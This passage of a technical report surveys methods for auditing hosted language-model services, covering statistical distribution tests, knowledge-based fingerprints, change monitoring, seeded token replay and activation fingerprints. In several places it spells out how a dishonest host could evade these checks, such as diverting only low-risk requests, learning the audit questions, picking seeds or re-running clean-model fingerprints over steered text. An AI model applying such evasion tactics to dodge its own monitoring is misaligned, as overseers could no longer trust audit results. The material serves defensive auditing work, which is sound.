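Neither test can reliably detect 8-bit copies, and for Gemma and Mistral they do little better than raising alarms at random. Passing is therefore almost no evidence that the host isn't serving one. Results also depend on the subject of the prompts. The rank-based test's result for 4-bit Gemma fell from 0.392 to 0.136 when the prompts were programming questions instead of general conversation.

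The rank-based test was also better than MMD at detecting fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful questions and answers, and the test detected the change within the first pass through the data. When they replaced one model with another, using pairs from five open-weight models, the test again had the highest average power of the methods they compared.

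They then audited each live endpoint many times and counted it as different if it failed more than half of its audits. Llama 3.2 3B failed 96% of audits at the host Nebius and 99% at Novita. Gemma 2 9B failed 31% at Nebius and Mistral 7B failed 19% at Hugging Face, so neither counted as different. As a control, they ran the same models on another type of graphics card, and those copies failed 6% to 9% of audits. The audits do not show why the Llama endpoints differed.

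The MMD test flagged the Mistral endpoint in every audit because Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character one position relative to the reference. After the researchers restored the space, the failure rate dropped to 21%. An auditor who skipped that step might have accused Hugging Face of serving a different model.

### When the host substitutes only some answers

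A host that sends a small share of its traffic to another model is much harder to catch. If the share is $q$, the average hosted answer moves only a fraction $q$ of the way toward the other model, and the MMD squares that movement:

$$\text{MMD}_{\text{mixed}} = q^2 \cdot \text{MMD}_{\text{full}}$$

If the host substitutes one answer in ten, the distance is only 1% of what it would be if the host substituted every answer. The distance behind the Cramér–von Mises statistic shrinks in the same way, and Zhu and colleagues derive that, for small differences, the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to it. Halving the share of substituted answers therefore roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

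This assumes that the host randomly chooses which requests to divert. A host that knew how the test worked could divert only the requests whose substituted answers were likely to get normal ranks. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the method against such a host.

### Why honest hosts fail too

Both tests compare the host with one exact configuration, which the auditor may have to guess. The rank-based test is very sensitive to changes in temperature or in the cutoff on unlikely tokens. This is useful if the host promised particular settings, but otherwise the test will flag a host that runs the right model with other settings. Even a model's developer can fail, since *API-TAIL* reports that the developer of the Qwen models applies a penalty of about 1.5 to words that have already appeared. An auditor who ran the downloaded model without that penalty would be comparing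 two different distributions.

*API-TAIL* deals with this by separating changes that affect all answers from changes that affect only some. A higher temperature makes every answer a little less predictable, whereas a substitute model writes particular answers that remain odd for the advertised model at any temperature. The auditor needs one hosted answer per prompt and uses the reference model to calculate how surprising each one is:

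$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$, the negative logarithm of its probability. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal at that point when the reference model is sampled at temperature $T$. For example, if an answer has a total surprisal of 52, and the reference model would average 30 with a variance of 36, the score is (52 − 30)/6, or about 3.7.

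The auditor next finds the single temperature at which the average score of the hosted answers is closest to zero, which corrects for most of the effect of the host's settings. Then the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a threshold for that count, the auditor generates answers from the reference model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, cutoffs, penalties and precisions, and a default system prompt. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that honest audits exceed no more than 5% of the time, then uses the largest of these counts as the threshold. In the experiments, the threshold was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

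TokenRhythm tried this on endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B through OpenRouter. Among the 26 endpoints it classed as honest, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. It also simulated hosts that replaced 10% of their answers, using six substitute models and both short and long replies. With 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

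The failures occurred when the substitute was the advertised model's closest relative, its previous release, Qwen3.6-27B. At 10% substitution, about 20 of 200 answers come from the substitute. With a threshold of 7, around eight of those must look odd before the test raises an alarm, which is unlikely when the two models write in nearly the same way. On short answers, the test's power was 0.33 or 0.42, depending on where TokenRhythm obtained the substitute's answers. On long answers from the developer's own platform, it was never more than 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced.

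When TokenRhythm calibrated the rank-based and MMD tests on the same range of configurations, they had no power against 10% substitution on short answers. Their thresholds had to be high enough that no legitimate change in temperature would raise an alarm, so the tests also missed the substitution. The result shows how much these tests depend on knowing the host's settings, but TokenRhythm did its own adaptation of the competing methods it compared with its own. It also could not inspect the endpoints, so it judged which were honest from their documentation, their advertised precision and a short probe. If one of the 26 was secretly replacing a few answers, the measured false alarm rate would include some correct alarms.

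An auditor has to decide which undisclosed changes a host may make. *API-TAIL* counts lower-precision copies as legitimate, and endpoints that openly served 4-bit weights passed its test on short answers. Allowing such copies is reasonable if the auditor is looking for a different model. A customer who paid for full precision would need a narrower range of legitimate configurations, and would get more false alarms from hosts whose settings fall outside it.

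### Looking for a tilt toward one vendor

Covert steering also changes the distribution of answers, so in principle any of these tests could detect it. The best evidence is for hidden prompts. It includes the results for prompts that disabled safety rules and one live case in *API-TAIL*, where an endpoint that documents adding its own system prompt failed 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones. But these prompts could affect answers on any subject. An instruction to mention vendor A only when someone asks about accounting software would leave most test answers unchanged.

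The closest thing to a logit policy in these experiments is Gao and colleagues' watermark, which added 2.5 to the logits of the preferred tokens throughout each answer. The push of 0.69 described earlier, applied only to a vendor's name, would be weaker and would affect far fewer tokens. Neither Gao and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, nor *API-TAIL* measured power against steering vectors, so an auditor can't use their figures to work out how many answers it would take to find one.

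Counting recommendations makes more sense for the shop owner. The auditor asks the reference model perhaps 1,000 times which accounting package a small shop should buy, and records how often it names vendor A. If it names vendor A in 30% of answers, the true rate is probably within about 3 percentage points of that. An honest host using the declared prompt and settings should match this baseline. As calculated earlier, about 70 hosted answers are usually enough to detect a rise to 46%.

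The count is a version of the MMD. Gao and colleagues explain that the auditor can choose which feature of an answer to compare. A feature that is 1 when the answer recommends A and 0 otherwise gives an MMD of $(0.46 - 0.30)^2$, or about 0.026. Comparing only one feature makes a small bias in it easier to find, but the test misses everything else, such as a host that kept A at 30% while describing B's drawbacks at greater length. The auditor should therefore also count how often each vendor appears and what the answers criticise.

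Asking the same question 70 times would be conspicuous, so the auditor should vary the wording and the details of the shop. Both systems must receive the same variations in the same proportions, or a difference in the questions could be mistaken for a difference between the host and the copy.

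## Checking resellers and closed models without the weights

Customers of a closed model have no copy of it to test the service against. Someone who bought access through a reseller can buy a few hundred answers directly from the developer and compare them with the reseller's. If the developer doesn't sell in the customer's country, a colleague elsewhere would have to collect those answers. A customer who already buys from the developer can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

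### Recognising a model by its answers

The MMD test needs only two sets of answers, so an auditor can use it to compare a reseller with the developer. However, a reseller's system prompt or temperature can make a genuine model fail the test. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on genuine models under six configurations, most of which gave the model a role such as customer support or medical triage. The test raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials.

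A behavioural fingerprint is a pattern in a model's answers that identifies it, ideally under any settings. LLMmap, the tool that Zhang and colleagues used in their study of shadow APIs, sends a fixed set of questions, and a trained program finds the known model whose answers are closest. Other methods request random numbers, because the numbers that come up most often differ from model to model. However, these can also shift with the temperature and the hardware.

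If a check always uses the same questions, a reseller can learn to recognise them, and could even train a cheap model to give the expected answers. Fang and colleagues report that other researchers have already trained a model this way.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting (KBF) uses obscure facts and generates new questions for each model it checks. Common facts are little help because other models gave the same answers as the reference model 78% to 96% of the time. On extremely obscure facts, the reference repeated its own answer only 39% to 45% of the time. On facts of intermediate obscurity, it repeated its answer 84% to 93% of the time, and other models agreed with it 44% to 79% of the time.

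Some of these repeatable answers are wrong, but they are still useful because the test measures agreement with the reference, not accuracy. Any well-informed model might give a compound's correct boiling point, but two unrelated models are less likely to give the same wrong one, since there are many possible wrong values.

To build a fingerprint, the auditor asks the developer's endpoint to propose obscure facts with numerical answers in 15 subjects, including chemistry, astronomy and programming. The auditor turns each fact into a question, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, for which GPT-5.4's stored answer is 126 °C. A small, cheap model then answers the same questions, and the auditor usually discards those where its answer matches that of the developer's model. Next, the auditor asks the developer's model the remaining questions again at a higher sampling temperature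 and keeps those it answers consistently, to within 3 degrees for boiling points. In the main experiment, this left between 105 and 681 questions for each model.

Even then, the reference sometimes contradicts its stored answers. The auditor therefore asks it every question once more, counts the disagreements, and calculates an upper limit, $p_0$, that the true rate of disagreement should exceed only with 1% confidence error. If the reseller then disagrees with $k$ of $n$ stored answers, the auditor calculates

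$$p = P(X \ge k), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p_0)$$

This is the chance that a system whose true disagreement rate is $p_0$ would produce at least $k$ disagreements. The reseller fails if that chance is below 5%.

Suppose the developer's endpoint disagrees with 4 of its own 200 answers. The observed rate is 2%, but with only 200 questions, the upper limit on the true rate is about 5.7%. A reseller would fail with 18 or more disagreements. An honest reseller should have about four, while one serving a different model might have dozens. The calculation treats the questions as independent, but KBF sends them in groups of ten, so a problem with one request could affect several answers.

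### How much a pass is worth

Fang and colleagues tested 16 hosted models from eight families. KBF detected the substitution in all 155 pairs where the substitute was in the same price tier as the advertised model or a cheaper one. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of a model against itself, or in 28 more such tests on an updated set of models in September 2026. If those 44 tests are independent, the results are still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 6.6%.

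KBF also worked on the configurations that caused trouble for the MMD test. It detected all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials. It also accepted all nine hosted reduced-precision copies that the researchers tried. This tolerance protects honest resellers, but it limits what the shop owner can conclude from a pass. A reseller could run the genuine model with a hidden instruction to recommend vendor A and probably still pass, because the instruction wouldn't change the model's recall of boiling points.

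Partial substitution is harder to detect than full substitution. Using recorded answers, the researchers simulated resellers that diverted a share of requests, chosen at random, to another model, and checked each reseller with two rounds of questions. In the easiest of eight model pairs, KBF reached a 95% detection rate when the reseller diverted 15% of requests. In the hardest, where GLM-5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reached that rate only when the reseller diverted 55%. A reseller that recognised the questions could evade detection more easily than the simulated ones, so the auditor should keep the questions private and replace them between audits.

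An audit of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, costs about $0.67, excluding question generation. In May 2026, generating questions for six earlier flagship models cost $7.07 in total, and an auditor can reuse the questions while the developer's endpoint remains stable. All 16 models were stable for seven weeks, but by September GLM-5's disagreement with its original answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An auditor who relied on the old answers could have accused an honest reseller, so it is safer to retest the developer's endpoint alongside the reseller's.

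### What audits of resellers have found

Zhang and colleagues identified 17 shadow APIs and directly audited three of them, testing eight models at each between September and December 2025. The table gives the closest match LLMmap found for each of the 24 endpoints.

| Advertised model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | As advertised | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | As advertised |
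| GPT-5-mini | As advertised | As advertised | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | As advertised |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | As advertised | As advertised | As advertised |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | As advertised | As advertised | As advertised |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | As advertised | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | As advertised | DeepSeek-Chat |

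Some of these 11 mismatches are probably more reliable than others. At service A, the supposed DeepSeek-Reasoner matched a version that doesn't reason before answering, and it scored 39 percentage points below the official model on a mathematics competition, which fits a substitution. The two endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on the same competition, which would be surprisingly good for a model of that size. The MMD test also distinguished both from GPT-5, so they probably did differ from the official service. But they may not have been GLM-4-9B, because LLMmap returns the closest model it knows and the true one may not have been in its library.

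Estimates of LLMmap's error rate also differ. In a trial with six endpoints of known identity, Zhang and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time. In Fang and colleagues' comparison, which used a wider range of models and their own adaptation of the tool, it wrongly flagged 5 of 16. At that rate, it would wrongly flag seven or eight of 24 honest endpoints.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove which model answered or show that the seller intended to deceive anyone. A match with the advertised model doesn't guarantee good service either. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions there was about 37%, compared with 84% from Google. The researchers suspect that the sellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning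 to save money.

KBF's field audit found fewer failures, flagging 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms, although two of the seven were close to the threshold. Across all eleven platforms in the study, it flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, and ten of those advertised Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive models tested. If all 42 endpoints had served the advertised model, a 5% false alarm rate would have produced about two flags. On one platform, the answers from the supposed Opus differed from the stored ones 47.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the reference.

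Seven platforms sold the same Claude models at two prices. KBF flagged the cheaper version of Opus on five of them and the more expensive version on one. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy, but they tested only 24 endpoints and compared different models and sellers. Paying more on the same platform may reduce the risk, but a buyer should still test the endpoint. Fang and colleagues recommend using KBF to decide which endpoints to investigate further, for example by asking for the provider's logs.

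### Watching a service over time

A customer who buys directly from the developer can record the service's answers today and compare later answers with them. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Stability Monitor that does this using text alone. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, then measures the distance between the new answers and the original ones.

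Stability Monitor combines evidence from successive readings with a statistic designed for repeated checks, so false alarms don't accumulate as they would with separate weekly tests. Demanding stronger evidence reduces false alarms but delays detection, a trade-off that *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats as central to monitoring. In controlled trials with hourly readings, Stability Monitor detected a new model, new serving software or 8-bit quantization at the next reading. It took 18 readings to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

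Where a service returns log probabilities, the single-token method of Chauvin and colleagues is much cheaper. For each possible first token, the auditor compares the average log probability in two periods:

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar{a}_i^{\text{new}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{old}}\right|$$

If the averages for three tokens move by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, $S$ is 0.2. As in the MMD test, shuffling shows how large $S$ would be by chance. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test and $332 for a benchmark of 100 algebra questions.

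The researchers used this method to monitor 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. But a provider can obstruct the method. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output when customers used GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, although its own API still allowed a single token.

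Many closed models don't return log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from text by finding prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied. Raising one of the tied logits by 0.05 would increase that token's probability from 50% to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to over 99% at a temperature of 0.01. At the lower temperature, a tiny change to the model can therefore turn an even mix of two answers into the same answer almost every time.

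The auditor finds these prompts by sending random single-token inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. The auditor then samples five of them 50 times each as a baseline, and samples each three times in later checks. Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate run on 53 inexpensive endpoints, they detected eight lasting changes in 23 days, and estimated that hourly checks would cost $0.52 a year per endpoint. The method doesn't work if the service hides the start of the model's output, as some reasoning models do, and it loses its advantage if customers can't lower the temperature.

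To catch a change in the recommendations, the shop owner also needs a private set of questions about accounting packages to ask regularly with the same wording and settings. Detecting a rise in recommendations for A from 30% to 46% would take about 145 answers from each period, rather than the 70 needed when the starting rate is known, because both rates are now uncertain.

### Routine updates and pinned versions

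Most of these alarms can have an innocent cause. When Stability Monitor flagged a change at the host Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though Nebius, one of the two that declined, said it made changes regularly. Log probabilities alone can't distinguish new hardware from a new model. After an alarm, an auditor can look for a published changelog, repeat the test and ask the provider, but may never learn the cause.

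Some detected changes are switches to a different model. One of the eight changes detected through tied tokens matched an entry in the changelog of the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a newer and larger model. The change was public, but software that kept requesting the old name would have received answers from the new model.

Developers often let customers request a particular release, usually by a date or version number in the model's name. This is called version pinning. It signals that the provider intends to keep serving that model, and it can protect a customer from being moved automatically to the next release. One dated version of GPT-4o, for example, showed no detected change between June and December 2025.

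A version number doesn't specify the hardware, serving software, filters or any hidden prompt, and customers can't use it to verify the weights. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several hosts of Kimi-K2-0905, an open-weight model with a release date in its name. Readings from its developer, Moonshot, were completely stable, but almost every reading from the host DeepInfra triggered an alarm. Regulators can face the same uncertainty. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model described in compliance documents may not be the one customers are using, so published evaluations may not apply to the service.

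These comparisons can't show that the developer is neutral. If the developer has steered its model toward vendor A, an honest reseller will pass on the same preference, and the reseller's model will match the developer's endpoint in an audit. Monitoring would also miss the steering if it began before the first baseline. To detect it, the shop owner would have to test the recommendations directly, for example by swapping the vendors' names in otherwise identical questions.

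## Replaying a provider's answers to confirm how they were computed

The tests so far rely on patterns across many answers. An auditor who has the weights can also run an answer the provider has delivered through a copy of the model and check whether the model would have chosen each token. This extracts much more information from each answer. However, the auditor can't require an exact match, because even an honest provider often can't reproduce its own text.

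### Why the same prompt can give different text

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

A forward pass contains many sums. Providers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software splits up each sum, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits depending on how busy the service is. A different type of chip or different serving software can also change the order of the additions.

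In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending one prompt 1,000 times to an open-weight Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. It got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens, according to the blog post *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*. The company attributed the differences to changes in server load. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), it noted that services running on other kinds of chips have the same problem.

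Thinking Machines then rewrote the low-level routines, called kernels, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same. The new kernels were slower, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that one test took 42 seconds instead of 26. SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, has since adopted the approach.

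If a provider and an auditor both used such kernels on identical hardware and software, the auditor could rerun a request and require the same text. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues point out in *DiFR* (2025) that real providers use many types of chip and often their own kernels, so auditors still need a check that tolerates rounding differences.

### Replaying an answer with a shared seed

Token-DiFR (short for "token divergence from reference") relies on how serving software picks tokens at random. Many programs add a random number to each token's logit and pick the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, each token is picked with exactly the probability the standard formula gives. The software generates these numbers from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence, so an auditor who knows the seed can add the same random numbers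 as the provider.

The auditor feeds the prompt and the delivered answer through the reference model in a single pass, which gives the logits at every position. This usually runs three to five times faster than writing the answer did. It also means that the auditor judges each token in light of the text actually delivered before it, so one early difference doesn't make the rest of the answer look wrong. The score for each position is

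$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

Here $\ell$ is a token's logit in the reference model, $g$ is its Gumbel noise and $T$ is the temperature. The provider delivered the token $t^*$, and the auditor's copy would have picked $\hat{t}$. If the two tokens are the same, the score is zero.

Suppose a model is choosing between vendors A, B and C, which have logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. The temperature is 1, and the seed produces noise of −0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. The totals are 1.7, 2.1 and 1.2, so an honest provider names B. A provider that secretly adds 0.69 to A's logit raises A's total to 2.39 and names A instead. In the auditor's copy, B still has the highest total, and the score is the gap between B and A, 2.1 − 1.7 = 0.4. Rounding can also change the winner, but usually only when two totals are almost equal. For the two smaller models in the study, 99.9% of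 tokens from honest setups scored below 0.25.

The auditor caps extreme scores, averages the rest over many tokens, and compares this average with those from setups known to be honest. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open-weight models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. The provider and the auditor typically chose the same token more than 98% of the time, although agreement fell to 95% when the largest model ran on different serving software. Copies quantized to 4 bits still agreed on 92% or 93% of tokens, so a short answer may contain no evidence of quantization.

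The researchers reported detection as AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from an altered setup scores higher than a batch from an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the largest model, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC of 0.9993 from 300 tokens. When they counted only thresholds with a false positive rate below 1%, the AUC was 0.977, and the auditor needed about 1,000 tokens for near-perfect detection. On the same model, the method couldn't reliably detect that the provider had used a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens, unless the auditor used the same type of chip as the provider.

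A host running a 4-bit copy can lower the temperature until its text is, on average, no more surprising to the reference model than genuine text. In the experiments, a simpler test based on average surprise then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked well. Token-DiFR can also detect 8-bit copies within a few thousand tokens, which the distribution tests described earlier could not do reliably.

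The study didn't test covert steering, but the formula shows how a push on the logits would affect the scores. In the earlier example, a push of 0.69 raised A's share of recommendations from 30% to 46%. With a fixed seed, about 16 in every 100 recommendations would switch to A, each with a score of no more than 0.69. Averaged over whole answers, those scores might be indistinguishable from rounding errors. If the auditor looked only at the tokens that name a vendor, they would find about eight mismatches in 50 recommendations, all in A's favour, whereas rounding alone would produce perhaps one.

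A provider that chose the seed itself could try several until one led to a recommendation of vendor A, and that answer would still pass the replay. The customer should therefore supply a seed with each request. vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, already allows this.

### Checking hosts without a seed

At a temperature of zero there is no sampling noise, so an auditor can check an ordinary host today without its help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and collected about 500,000 tokens per host. They compared the scores with those of four versions they ran themselves: the standard 16-bit model, one with 8-bit weights, one with 4-bit weights, and one with a compressed KV cache, the store of intermediate results from earlier text.

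Groq scored between the standard model and the version with a compressed cache, which fits its claim to run at close to 16-bit precision. Silicon Flow scored close to the 8-bit version, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format, which included an older system prompt, and the researchers think this explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that a host's setup differs from the auditor's, but not that its answers are worse.

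A host could easily cheat a check that relies on greedy queries by running the genuine model only when a customer sets the temperature to zero. Such a check can also miss a small push toward one option that leaves another as the top choice.

### Fingerprints of the model's activations

Two quite different forward passes can produce the same token, so tokens alone give an auditor only limited evidence of how an answer was computed. A provider can supply more evidence by also sending an activation fingerprint, a compressed record of the values computed inside the model.

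In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) record the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer, with their positions, once every 32 tokens. Rounding affects large values less than small ones, so these are the easiest to reproduce on other hardware. To save space, the provider sends the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. This takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 bytes per token for the full activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The auditor runs the text through the reference model and counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. The check fails if more than 38 exponents differ or if the remaining digits differ too much.

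Honest runs on different chips and software never had more than 28 mismatches, while substituted models had at least 125. The researchers also tried three hidden system prompts. An instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement when asked about health caused at least 95 mismatches, one to avoid discussing homelessness and poverty caused at least 74, and a short one to praise tacos caused at least 67. The test conversations came from a general collection covering many subjects, so the hidden prompts seem to have caused mismatches even in answers unrelated to their instructions. Ong and colleagues caution that minor changes to a prompt, or slight fine-tuning, would be much harder to detect.

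Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix that the provider and auditor share. This turns thousands of numbers into a few while roughly preserving the distances between sets of activations. The auditor then measures the distance between the provider's compressed activations and its own.

The auditor needs the full model for either method. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by having a trusted platform train small networks to recognise one model's activations. The provider sends a vector of 1,024 numbers calculated from its activations for the user's prompt. The user feeds this vector into one small network, and the prompt and a secret code into another, then checks that the two results are close. The check takes less than a hundredth of a second. If it didn't use a secret, a provider could calculate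 a passing vector without running any language model, which worked in 99.9% of attempts. Providers could also learn to produce passing vectors from enough examples, so the platform has to change the secret every few hundred queries and eventually retrain the networks.

| Method | What the provider sends | Extra data | Reported detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Text produced with an agreed seed | None | 4-bit weights: AUC 0.9993 from 300 tokens |
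| TOPLOC | The 128 largest activation values, every 32 tokens | About 8 bytes per token | Every substituted model and hidden prompt tested, with no false alarms |
| SVIP | A vector calculated from the prompt's activations | About 4 KB per query | Accepts a smaller substitute in under 3% of queries; flags an honest provider in under 5% |
| Activation-DiFR | A random projection of the activations | 0.4 to 30 bytes per token to detect a compressed KV cache | 4-bit weights: AUC 0.9997 from 2 tokens |

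These figures come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In the one direct comparison, Karvonen and colleagues found that Activation-DiFR needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC to detect a compressed KV cache with the same accuracy.

### A genuine fingerprint on someone else's text

An activation fingerprint shows that the advertised model could produce those activations from a text, but not that the model wrote the text. A host could have a cheaper model write the answer, then run it through the advertised model to get a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this. The substitution is even easier with SVIP because its fingerprint covers only the prompt.

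Karvonen and colleagues argue that a host has little reason to do this, since it must still run the advertised model, the expense it wanted to avoid. But by their own figures, processing a finished text is three to five times more efficient than generating one, so a host could still save something.

An operator that wants to promote vendor A doesn't need to save money, so it could write the answer under a hidden prompt or a steering vector, then run the same words through the clean model and send the fingerprint from that second run. A logit policy doesn't need the second run because it acts after the last layer, so the model's activations for the delivered text are identical to those from a run without the policy.

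Token-DiFR is better suited to finding steering because it checks the choice of each token. An answer written under a hidden prompt would contain words that the clean model would not have picked with the same seed, and running the clean model over the text afterwards wouldn't change them. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both kinds of check when the stakes are high, because checking activations detects small changes to the calculation much sooner.

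### How many answers to check

Replaying every answer would be expensive, so an auditor would normally check a random sample. If a provider alters a share $q$ of its answers, the chance that $n$ random checks include at least one altered answer is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If 1% of answers are altered and the auditor checks 300, the chance of catching at least one altered answer is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance is about three divided by the share of altered answers. This number hardly changes whether the service has given a million answers or a billion.

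The provider must not know in advance which answers the auditor will check. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a real use of this arrangement, in training a model that relied on text generated by computers the developers didn't control. The computers' owners send TOPLOC fingerprints with their text, and validators can check a random selection. Owners are rewarded for valid work and penalized for invalid work, which gives them a reason to be honest every time.

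The calculation also assumes that the auditor will recognise any altered answer they check. That is reasonable if the provider has substituted a completely different model and the auditor checks activation fingerprints, but much less so if a small change to the logits altered a single word. If the auditor recognises only half of the altered answers, the chance of finding at least one in 300 checks falls to about 78%.

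The assumption most likely to fail is that altered answers are spread evenly across subjects. Suppose one question in 10,000 is about accounting software, and the operator alters every answer to those questions and no others. Three hundred random checks would have only a 3% chance of including an altered answer, while any check of a question about accounting software would include one. The shop owner's auditor should therefore sample separately from each subject where someone might gain from a bias.

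Alterations can also cluster by user. The 2025 routing fault at Anthropic tended to affect the same people repeatedly, and about 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests while it lasted had at least one message misrouted. Anyone sampling from a single customer's account could easily have missed the problem or overestimated it.

### Finding faults in an honest service

That fault was one of three that overlapped at Anthropic in August and September 2025, and they show why an honest provider might want to replay its own answers. The hardest one to find began when Anthropic rewrote the code that selects tokens. The new code triggered a bug in the compiler for one type of chip, and the bug sometimes excluded the most likely token. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku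 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September.

Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and may still give the right answer. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. A replay can help with both problems. It scores each token, so a mistake counts even if the model recovers. Software can score the tokens without anyone reading the conversation.

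Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, simulated a similar fault in open-weight models. For 1% of tokens, the software ignored the logits and picked at random from the 2 or 32 most likely tokens. Token-DiFR detected both versions in Llama 3.1 8B. In the largest model, the standard average missed the milder version, but an average of only the most extreme scores detected it from 10,000 tokens. Replay can detect such a fault only if the reference doesn't share it. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, so it could use one to check another.

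### What the auditor needs from the provider

Replaying an answer with Token-DiFR requires the weights, the sampling settings, the seed, the provider's method of generating noise, and the whole input, including the system prompt and any text the assistant looked up. If a host keeps a legitimate system prompt secret, its customers can't reproduce its answers, although an auditor bound by confidentiality could. Some providers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. The auditor would then need a record of how each token was accepted or replaced. Activation fingerprints don't need the seed, but the provider has to modify its software to produce them.

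Customers of closed models usually have none of this (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). Several proposals from 2026 keep the random checks but replace the replay with cryptographic proofs, which a later section covers. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model and sends a commitment to its logits with each answer. The provider needs to store only about 1 KB per token until the deadline for requesting an audit. The auditor's requests look like any other customer's, so the provider commits to its logits before it knows which answers it will have to justify. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs for a random sample of a model's layers. It comes from TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the method in its own network and so has a commercial interest in it.

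## Testing for hidden promotion of products

People who ask an assistant for shopping advice can test it by asking the same kind of question many times and counting how often it recommends each product, even though most of them can't replay its answers or read its system prompt. Such tests have become more useful since several assistants began to carry advertising, because their operators now earn money from companies whose products also come up in ordinary answers.

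### What the companies promise

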